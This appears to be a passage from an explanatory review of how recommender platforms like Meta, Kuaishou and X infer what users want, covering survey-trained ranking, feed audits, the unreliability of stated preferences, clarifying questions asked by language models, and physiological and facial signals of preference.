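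Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" is arguably the closest to what users would want a platform to ask, but it did not improve predictions of whether users would return. A company that chose its questions by their effect on retention would drop it. Meta has not been that strict, since it uses the interest question in Reels even though that question did not improve those predictions either. But neither project describes what Meta would do if a change made people more satisfied and less likely to come back.

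The question about returning asks people to predict their own behaviour, so it isn't quite a stated preference either. Someone trying to spend less time on the app could honestly answer "very likely" while wishing they wouldn't return. The model in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) distinguishes between the lasting value a person gets from an item and the immediate pull to choose it. On that view, engagement may be a poor guide to what people value, and return visits could be too if temptation also brings people back to the app.

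In Meta's defence, coming back takes more of a decision than lingering on a video that is already playing. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. They also describe a Facebook experiment in which randomly chosen users got a feed with fewer corrections for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. If that result is typical, a company that wants users to keep returning over several years has reason to avoid some of the content that would raise engagement this month.

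The same experiment is a reason to be careful with a 14-day test, which would have ended while the lower-quality feed still looked better. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only next-day return and two weeks of live use, and do not establish longer-run value to users. They also note that each answer concerns a single video. Someone might be glad to have seen each of forty videos and still regret the hour spent watching them, and the survey would miss this. Meta's list of unsolved problems includes bias in who receives and answers the survey, and a lack of diversity in recommendations.

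*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want (2022)* proposes that platforms use surveys to check whether changes that raise engagement tend to lower the satisfaction people report. If they do, the content is more like junk food than salad, and the platform may need to rely less on engagement. On Reels, survey ratings and engagement rose together, so the test found no such conflict, though it could hardly have detected one that takes years to appear. Researchers have compared stated preference and engagement more directly by ranking posts from X by stated preference.

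### Kuaishou's version

Kuaishou also trains its ranking system on survey answers, but it asks viewers about satisfaction and lets them say that they are uncertain. Li and colleagues worried that the behavioural data would outweigh the few survey answers, so they gave the answers a separate set of parameters, trained to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. A further training step, adapted from a method for training chatbots on people's preferences, moves the main ranking towards the same order.

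In a seven-day test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, while dissatisfied ones fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent, and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.04%. TikTok's surveys about unwanted videos produced similar results. *USM* reports that the launched model reduced user reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, and that an earlier improvement to the model raised long-term retention by 0.01%. On all three platforms, learning from survey answers noticeably reduced complaints or dissatisfaction but barely changed how often people came back.

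A later Kuaishou project made better use of behavioural data without adding new survey answers to the training. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that behavioural predictions often disagree, as when a viewer seems likely to watch a video for a long time but unlikely to like it. The researchers took such disagreement as a sign that behaviour may be misleading about satisfaction, and gave these cases more weight during training. This improved both a ranking system trained on behaviour and the one trained with questionnaires. The researchers still used questionnaire answers to check whether the new rankings were closer to what viewers wanted.

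## The X feed: what users engage with and what they say they want

Survey ratings and engagement rose together on Facebook Reels, but on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, they diverged on political posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system picked for people with the posts those people said they wanted. They preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

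Twitter's system at that time ranked posts by predicting how likely a user was to engage with them in ten ways, including replying, retweeting (passing a post on to one's own followers) and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Most of the ten are deliberate acts, unlike the passive signals in news and search, but the company still had to infer from them what a person wanted to see.

### Two feeds from the same person

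In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online work. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed, while an overlay kept them from reading the posts early. At the same time, the researchers retrieved from Twitter the ten most recent posts by accounts the participant followed. This chronological feed was the baseline. It also reflects whom people chose to follow, so those choices alone can't explain a difference between the two feeds.

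Participants then answered questions about each of the roughly twenty posts, shown in random order. They judged which emotions the author was expressing and reported which they felt themselves. If they considered a post political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Lastly, they said whether they "want to be shown tweets like" that one when they use Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

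The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
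| Anger felt by readers, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers want posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers want posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Unless the ranking also changed how much politics people saw, they must have liked its other posts somewhat more than the chronological feed's. Engagement therefore gave some indication of what people wanted. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political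 posts.

Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Their politics might also have affected which authors they saw as angry or hostile, so Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the posts and got similar results. The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects. However, a randomised trial did find that X's ranked feed shifted political opinions, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

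### Re-ranking the posts by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts. They scored each post 1 for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

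Most of that improvement came from showing people fewer posts from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common as before, and the new feed did not make people feel significantly better about the other side than Twitter's ranking had. A platform that gave people what they asked for could therefore make their feeds both more pleasant and more one-sided.

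An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, found the opposite. It defined people's own group by race or religion, and ranking by engagement showed people more content from that group than ranking by stated preference did. Political loyalty may differ because people endorse it on reflection, in which case asking them what they want will not remove the bias toward their own side.

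A feed based on what users say they want might not have to show them more posts from their own side. Users could give only three answers, so many posts tie, and a platform can choose among tied posts without showing people anything they say they want less. When the researchers broke ties by favouring less hostile posts, hostility to the other side fell sharply and people did not see more of their own side. The pool also had only twenty posts, about half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. People may be willing to read civil posts from their opponents, but the pool might have included hardly any.

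A feed on a real platform would probably change less than this one did, because Milli and colleagues ranked posts by answers users had already given. A platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers, and even Meta's survey-trained model was often wrong.

### Comparing the feed with people's general values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values in life instead of about particular posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which distinguishes 19 basic values such as caring, achievement, tradition and independence of thought.

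A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts by accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks for them. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated whether posts by followed accounts were more likely to be promoted to the For You feed when they expressed a given value. They call this amplification. Posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition were amplified the most, while posts about caring for others and being dependable were less likely to be promoted.

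To compare these results with what participants cared about, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It takes two rankings of the same n things and the difference d between the two positions of each thing:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The researchers calculated ρ for each participant and averaged the results.

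| Participants' values compared with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | +0.302 | – | – |
| Amplification in the For You feed | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification, in a replication | – | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | – | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | – | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | – | −0.070 | +0.056 |

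People mostly followed accounts whose posts fitted their values, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ in this. X's ranking favoured posts that fitted less well. For Republicans this mismatch was close to zero, and the replication found a slight match, so the evidence for a mismatch is secure only for Democrats and for the sample as a whole.

An average of −0.150 is also a modest mismatch. With 19 values, the formula implies that a value's position in the two rankings typically differed by 8.3 places (the square root of the average d²). Two unrelated rankings would differ by 7.7 places and exactly opposite ones by 11. For the accounts people followed, the figure was 6.5. The For You feed therefore matched people's values slightly less well than an unrelated ranking would, but it was far from reversing them.

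The paper reports one amplification coefficient for each value across participants and compares it with each person's priorities, so the figures appear to describe the feed's general slant. If so, a feed that favours tradition and obeying rules would suit Republicans better than Democrats even if X treated both groups identically, and the gap between the parties would be weak evidence that the system had learned something wrong about Democrats in particular.

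### How a reply can count as interest

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost things they agree with, but they sometimes reply to posts because they object to them. If a woman often replies to posts that infuriate her, the ranking system will predict more replies to such posts and show her more of them, which gives her more to answer. This happens even if she meant her replies only for the people who wrote the posts and didn't want to see more like them.

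X scores a post by multiplying the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, such as replying or liking, by a weight for that action. In 2023, X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code that X published in August 2026, gives a weight of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Replies are much rarer than likes, so part of their higher weight only makes up for their rarity.

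Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the woman has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. On likes and replies alone, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. She would never like a certain politician's post, but she has a 3% chance of replying to say how wrong it is. That post scores 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 and appears above the photo.

She could correct this by pressing "not interested". A predicted "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the code by a user named Mick. A 0.2% chance of her pressing it would therefore lower the politician's score by 0.086 and put the photo back on top. The system gives a stated objection far more weight than a reply, but when someone argues with a post instead of dismissing it, the system has only the reply as evidence.

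The direct evidence for this account is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 if that share refers to the same records, and the researchers had to divide them between two parties. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. Some publicity for the study overstated its results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, yet the likes and reposts that made up over 90% of the engagement fitted people's values fairly well.

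Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said in response to the study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). He also said the company had known that angry replies were producing more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X changed this in July 2026 by boosting the reply predictor for friends' posts, and that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though he gave no data for that figure.

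Bier called the change a 15-fold boost. The code that JOPR describes adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 if the two people follow each other and the post is an original one, so a predicted reply then counts four times as much as before. In the example, the friend's photo would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 and overtake the politician's post, whose score would not change.

X has since targeted posts written to attract replies. Its code from early December 2026 includes a rule for labelling these posts and ignoring predicted replies to them, although Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force. Both changes use clues about the author or the post to guess what a reply means. Neither would catch a stranger's sincere post that she finds outrageous.

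### Feeds ranked by values that people choose

An alternative is to let people say which values they want in their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers tried this with posts from participants' own For You feeds. GPT-4o, another language model, scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, and each value received a weight w between −1 and 1. With x for the post's score on a value, its place in the feed depended on:

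score = Σ wx

For example, someone might give caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth then gets 4 − 1 = 3 points, and ranks below a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for wealth.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then ranked posts by one of each person's most important values and showed the result beside X's own ranking, without saying which was which. Participants correctly picked the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised a feed ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but one ranked by interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others) 47.1% of the time.

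In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. Later, they tried to recognise which feeds of new posts used their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. The drop matters because most people care about more than one thing, and users who can't tell whether a control has worked will struggle to correct their settings.

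Part of the difficulty may lie in the scores, because people do not agree closely on what a post expresses. Human raters who judged the same posts differed from the average of the other raters by about 1.07 points on the seven-point scale. The model did about as well as a person, differing from the human average by 0.95 points. The same uncertainty affects the comparison of values with the For You feed.

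These experiments show that people can often recognise a feed ranked by their values, but not that they prefer it. A feed full of caring posts might be easy to identify but dull to read. Ranking by values also wouldn't avoid the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger and speculated, while admitting to a lack of data, that many people would choose a diverse set of posts if they stopped to think about it.

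### Did people want the posts they argued with?

People may want to see a post even if it doesn't match their general values. A man who ranks tradition near the bottom may still enjoy photographs of a village festival, or want to know what the politicians he votes against are planning. The 19 values also leave out much of what makes a post worth reading, such as whether it is funny or comes from a friend.

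In the slider experiment, 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders chose settings that had an average correlation of 0.39 with their general values, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the settings. A feed that gave people exactly the mix of values they asked for might therefore score around 0.4 against their general values, not 1. The +0.302 for followed accounts is not far below that, so people seem to choose accounts about as well as this test could detect. The −0.150 for amplification is much lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different types of correlation, but it suggests that the For You feed leans away from what people would ask for. It doesn't show which posts they would rather not have seen.

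People may also choose to argue. Writing a reply takes more effort than lingering on a post or tapping a heart, and people usually take effort as a sign that someone means what they do. A woman who cares deeply about equality may answer a racist post because of that value. If researchers score only the post, they will count her as acting against what she believes, even though her reply expresses it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention earlier research in which some people wanted to see the misinformation their friends and family were reading so that they could talk to them about it.

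*New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)*, from the journal newsletter obhdp (2024), summarises six studies by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz on what they call the confrontation effect. Information that contradicted people's beliefs outraged them, and the outrage made them engage more with the topic, especially when they considered it important or the information was framed as a threat. In Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, Mochon describes people as "strongly driven to voice their outrage". People who feel driven to answer a post may want to do so, but they may also regret it afterwards, and even those who are glad they answered may not want more posts like it.

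People's stated preferences count against the idea that most of them want arguments. Milli and colleagues' participants wanted the ranked feed's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, and the posts they didn't want came disproportionately from the other political side. Northwestern University (2026) describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. People whose feeds were chronological, or had a more diverse mix of posts than engagement ranking would give them, saw less contentious content and still enjoyed the platform. If arguments were a large part of what people came for, their enjoyment should have suffered. However, these results are averages, which could hide a minority who relish debate.

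The answers are also hard to interpret because what appeals to people immediately can differ from what they value in the long run. An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests that people enjoy reading what they actually want more than what they ideally want, but feel their time was less well spent. Someone who enjoys a quarrel but disapproves of the habit could therefore honestly answer either yes or no to Milli and colleagues' question.

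Milli and colleagues asked people about posts on X but didn't record which ones they went on to reply to, while Epstein and colleagues recorded replies without asking whether people had been glad to see the posts. Neither study therefore shows how often a reply means "show me more". To find out, someone would have to ask people whether they wanted more posts like the ones they had just replied to. X is well placed to do this because its ranking code, as JOPR describes it, already reserves the twelfth position in the feed for an occasional survey.

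## How reliable people's answers are

The audit of Twitter's feed relied on people's answers about which posts they wanted, and Meta and Kuaishou also rely on people's answers when they train models on surveys. But people can be wrong about what they prefer, change their minds within weeks, or overstate what they will do. When an answer and a passive signal disagree, the answer may be wrong.

### Choice blindness

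In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had just rejected. The participant then had to explain the choice while looking at the wrong photograph.

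Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked little alike, they immediately noticed at most 27%. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might cite dark hair as the reason. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

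The effect also occurs with jam and tea. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised replication with faces in Singapore, people noticed 16.9% of swaps immediately. Their preferences also moved towards the face they believed they had chosen, but the shift did not last for days or weeks.

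The main objection is that people may notice a swap and not mention it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents mentioned only about 10% of the manipulations at the time, but more than half afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection directly by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. On a computer, 41 people chose between colour photographs and another 23 chose between faces, with eight swaps per person.

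| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps they could pick out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Pupils widened at the swaps whether or not people said anything. Many of those who kept quiet explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

This is strong evidence that people noticed swaps in the photographs without saying so. The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used, because people could later identify fewer than a third of the swaps they had let pass. They may have forgotten which unfamiliar faces they had seen. People in the original 2005 experiment also couldn't have blamed a swap on pressing the wrong key, and Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up. The original figures probably include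 some people who noticed and stayed silent, but it is hard to say how many.

The experiments give more reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. Participants had pointed to a face before the trick began, and nothing suggests they had pointed to the wrong one. In Grassi and colleagues' study, they were also more likely to report a swap when they had felt confident in their choice. Asking people which of two things they prefer is therefore more reliable than asking them why, though both are least reliable when people hardly care. Some participants noticed a swap but didn't mention it, so passive signals can mislead too. A company that treats a lack of complaints as approval would misjudge everyone who noticed a mistake and let it go.

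### Rating the same film twice

People also contradict themselves when nobody is tricking them. *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* (2022) describes an experiment in which 212 people re-rated 40 films that they had earlier given between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. They were likely to change their opinions within a few weeks. Ratings of films that people feel lukewarm about probably change most, so ratings of favourites may be more stable.

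This inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can appear. Suppose a person's ratings of a film vary randomly around a settled view, with standard deviation σ. The average squared error of a prediction is then:

error² = (prediction − settled view)² + σ²

A better model can reduce the first term to zero, but it can't touch the second. Recommender researchers call this floor the magic barrier.

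The same limit applies to yes-or-no questions. Suppose, for illustration, that people answer against their settled view 10% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, their answers will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and a model that predicted every settled view correctly would still match only 90% of their answers. Noisy answers can therefore make a model look less accurate than it is. With this much noise, the 71.5% accuracy of Meta's Reels model against survey answers would correspond to about 77% accuracy against viewers' settled views.

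Noise also makes it hard to tell good systems apart. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compared three recommenders on repeated rounds of ratings by the same users of the same items, and found that the recommenders' ranking could change from one round to another. A small improvement in accuracy may therefore be due only to when people gave their ratings.

### Saying more than one would do

Unlike random errors, some errors in people's answers mostly go in one direction. One example is hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to say they would pay or do more than they really do. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combined 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people said they would pay twice as much as they really would.

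The size of the bias varies widely. In a review by Kanya (2019), stated payments averaged 3.2 times actual payments, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. The pooled estimate, which gives less weight to imprecise studies, was 1.79. The surveys of hypothetical and actual payments also differed in their methods, so part of the gap may be unrelated to people's honesty or self-knowledge.

Answers about feeds could have a similar bias, because it takes no effort to tell a video app to show more long documentaries, but watching one takes an evening. However, the factor of two comes from questions about money, and there is no reason to expect the same number for feeds.

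People may also say things to influence the listener. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, used records of 42 people playing a repeated game against AI agents. Both sides gained from cooperating, but a player gained more by defecting while the other cooperated. People could talk to the agent before each decision, and in the rounds analysed they defected 27.6% of the time after saying they would cooperate.

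Eight language models then predicted the decisions. When comparing a round in which a player cooperated with one in which a player defected, they gave the cooperative round the higher score 80% of the time using earlier decisions, 70% using only the conversations, and 79% using both. Earlier decisions were therefore the better predictor, and adding the conversations brought no detectable improvement. However, the players had a reason to mislead their opponent, while people telling a news app about their interests usually don't. The task was also to predict behaviour, which favours past behaviour as evidence.

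### People who do not answer

Even perfectly honest and consistent answers can mislead if they come from an unusual group. If a share r of the people asked reply, the error in the average answer is:

error = (1 − r) × (average among those who reply − average among those who don't)

In a made-up example, 2% of viewers reply to a satisfaction question, and 60% of them are satisfied, compared with 75% of the viewers who don't reply. The survey would show 60% satisfaction, when the true figure for all viewers is 74.7%. Asking ten times as many viewers would reduce the random error in the survey's result but would not close this gap.

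A low response rate is harmless if the people who reply think like the people who don't, but the survey can't show whether they do. Weighting the answers, as Meta does, only partly solves this. Perhaps the best argument for passive signals, therefore, is that they exist even for people who never answer questions.

### In defence of asking

Much of the case against relying on people's answers is that they are noisy, but averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If the errors are independent and a single answer has standard deviation σ, the average of n answers has standard deviation σ/√n, so asking four times halves the noise. The gain is smaller in practice because people may remember their last answer. Random errors also largely cancel out when a model is trained on thousands of people's answers. Recording more readers does not remove the effect of confusion on dwell time, because confusion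 tends to lengthen dwell time and so shifts the average.

Better questions can reduce hypothetical bias, although repetition won't remove it. Researchers can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called "cheap talk". They can also ask people how sure they are of their answers and adjust for the doubtful ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found that both methods significantly reduce the bias.

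Checking people's answers against their behaviour also assumes that the behaviour is the correct answer. That is reasonable for a shop that wants to forecast sales, but less so for a man who watches videos until two every morning and says he wants to stop. By the standard of hypothetical bias, his statement is the error. Yet he can say that he wants to behave differently, which his viewing record can't show. Whether his statement should take priority over his behaviour is partly a moral question, which measuring accuracy can't settle.

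### When a language model asks the questions

A language model can generate questions about whatever is missing from a particular request, whereas a survey has the same questions for everyone. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 388 people, who each spent five minutes expressing their preferences on a subject such as which articles they would read. Answering GPT-4's questions often produced more useful information than writing instructions or labelling examples, and people found it less effort.

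More recent experiments have tried to get the same information from fewer questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it can be expected to bring:

value = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of the best guess now

For example, suppose a traveller chose an aisle seat on nine of her last ten flights. If her habits are a fair guide, an assistant that books an aisle seat will be right about 90% of the time, so asking her can improve its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If she chose an aisle seat on only five of the ten, asking can improve it by up to 50 points.

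Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask valuable questions. They removed details from descriptions of pictures, let the model question a simulated user who knew the missing details, and rewarded it for each one it recovered. Then 76 people tried to recreate pictures with an image generator, answering up to 15 questions per picture and stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
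|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People got better results in less time, although they had to read and write more. They also stopped sooner when the questions were better. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough. If so, an unanswered question isn't always a sign of impatience. Questions about this task were unusually easy to answer because people could see the picture throughout. Someone who hasn't yet decided what they want has nothing similar to check.

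Another way to ask fewer questions is to infer several preferences from one answer. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied simulated users with no history, who differed in how they wanted a chatbot to explain things. Their system first learns which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one changes the estimate for the other. After five questions, responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by trial and error. Unlike real people, the simulated users never got bored or contradicted themselves.

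*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared asking with inference from past behaviour more directly. The researchers gave AI agents a phone with 3,051 recorded events from a fictional owner's life and 130 incomplete requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The history shows which restaurant the owner means, but only the owner knows the time and the number of guests. The table shows how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did when it could choose whether to ask questions, and when the researchers added a step for asking before it started the task.

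| | Asking if it chose to | Added step for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |
| Tasks entirely correct | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Correct details, where the history held the answer | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Correct details, where only the user knew | 41.5% | 82.0% |
| Share of its requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% |

With about one extra message per task, the agent nearly doubled its score on details that only the user knew, but more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. A real user would probably tire of them faster than the simulated one did. More history did not remove the need to ask. When the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant events instead of none, its score on details found in the history rose from 35% to 63%, but its score on details that only the user knew barely changed. Ning and colleagues deliberately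 wrote tasks with details that the history could not supply, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often everyday requests need a question.

Longer questioning doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults about their lives for about an hour each, then had another model use the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 moral and social dilemmas. The second model was right 40.0% of the time, while guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. Noise in people's answers can't explain the failure, because it affected both methods. In 85% of the errors they examined, the transcript contained nothing that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain some information about the participants, since they helped the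 model guess people's personality types.

People tend to like assistants that ask first. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) tested a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions. Users preferred its answers for precision and focus in 82% of cases, and for correctness in 66%. But being asked can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with requirements that the assistant had to meet. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement, for instance by missing an installation deadline.

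People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about, even though the question was about a preference and the error broke a separate requirement. A company that judged its assistant's questions by how often users accept the recommendations would therefore count some of these missed errors as successes.

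## Faces, heart rate and brain signals

Some researchers look for signs of preference in the body because people's answers are noisy and most people never give any. Market researchers, for example, record brain activity, pulse and facial movements, hoping to detect reactions that shoppers won't admit to or don't notice. This takes little effort from the shopper once the equipment is in place. But inferring a preference from a faster pulse takes several steps, more than inferring one from a click.

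### From a faster pulse to a preference

Suppose a man's smartwatch records his pulse rising from 70 to 95 beats a minute while he watches a horror film trailer. Software that recommends films would first have to infer his arousal, meaning how activated his body is. Climbing stairs or drinking coffee would also raise his pulse, but he has been sitting still, so the software correctly infers that the trailer caused the arousal.

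The software then has to infer an emotion, but both fear and delight can raise the pulse. Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues (2022) point out in *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* that heart rate and skin response (changes in sweating) can show that people are aroused, but not whether their reaction is positive or negative. Perhaps the software takes the genre into account and correctly guesses that the man is afraid.

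Software that correctly detects a viewer's fear still has to infer what the viewer wants. A man who watches horror films to be frightened may be just as scared as his wife, who hated the trailer. If the software treats fear as a bad sign, it will stop recommending horror films to him, but if it treats fear as a good sign, it will recommend more of them to her.

Errors accumulate along this chain. Imagine that each of the three inferences is a choice between two options and is right with probability p. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the final guess is right with probability:

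[1 + (2p − 1)³] / 2

When each inference is right 80% of the time, the final guess is right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. It would be lower if two errors didn't sometimes cancel out.

Engineers can train a model to predict people's stated preferences directly from the recordings, without identifying emotions first. But if fear goes with liking in some people and with disliking in others, a model trained on one group may fail on another. It therefore matters a great deal whether researchers tested their model on people whose data was not used to train it.

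### Scowling and anger

A pulse sensor can't tell fear from delight, but software with a camera could identify an emotion from the face alone if each basic emotion had its own expression. *From seeing to showing* recounts how the psychologist Paul Ekman argued, from research in different cultures, that people everywhere recognise certain facial expressions of emotion. His basic emotions included happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

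*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) checked this idea against more than 1,000 published findings. An observer can safely infer anger from a scowl only if people usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and seldom scowl otherwise (specificity). Reliability is the share of angry moments that a scowl would reveal, so it corresponds to recall.

In a 2019 article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They might instead cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp, and they also scowl when concentrating. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives a figure of about 35%, but this includes partial scowls and applies to people in urban cultures. Both figures show weak reliability by the usual cutoffs, which count 20 to 39% as weak, 40 to 69% as moderate and 70% or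 more as strong. Supporters of Ekman's view suggested these cutoffs, but for experiments in which people name the emotion in a photograph.

The difference between 25% and 35% matters less than how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 25% of her angry moments and 5% of her other moments. She spends 1.25% of her time scowling in anger and 4.75% scowling for other reasons, so only 21% of her scowls express anger. Raising the 25% to 35% would increase that share to 27%. Keeping the 25% but having her scowl in only 1% of her other moments would increase it to 57%, though software that relied on scowls would still miss three quarters of her anger.

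Professional actors don't follow the standard expressions closely either. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. They asked 839 people to rate the emotions in the scenarios, and three experts recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. Of the 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Some actors made similar smiles in response to scenarios that evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

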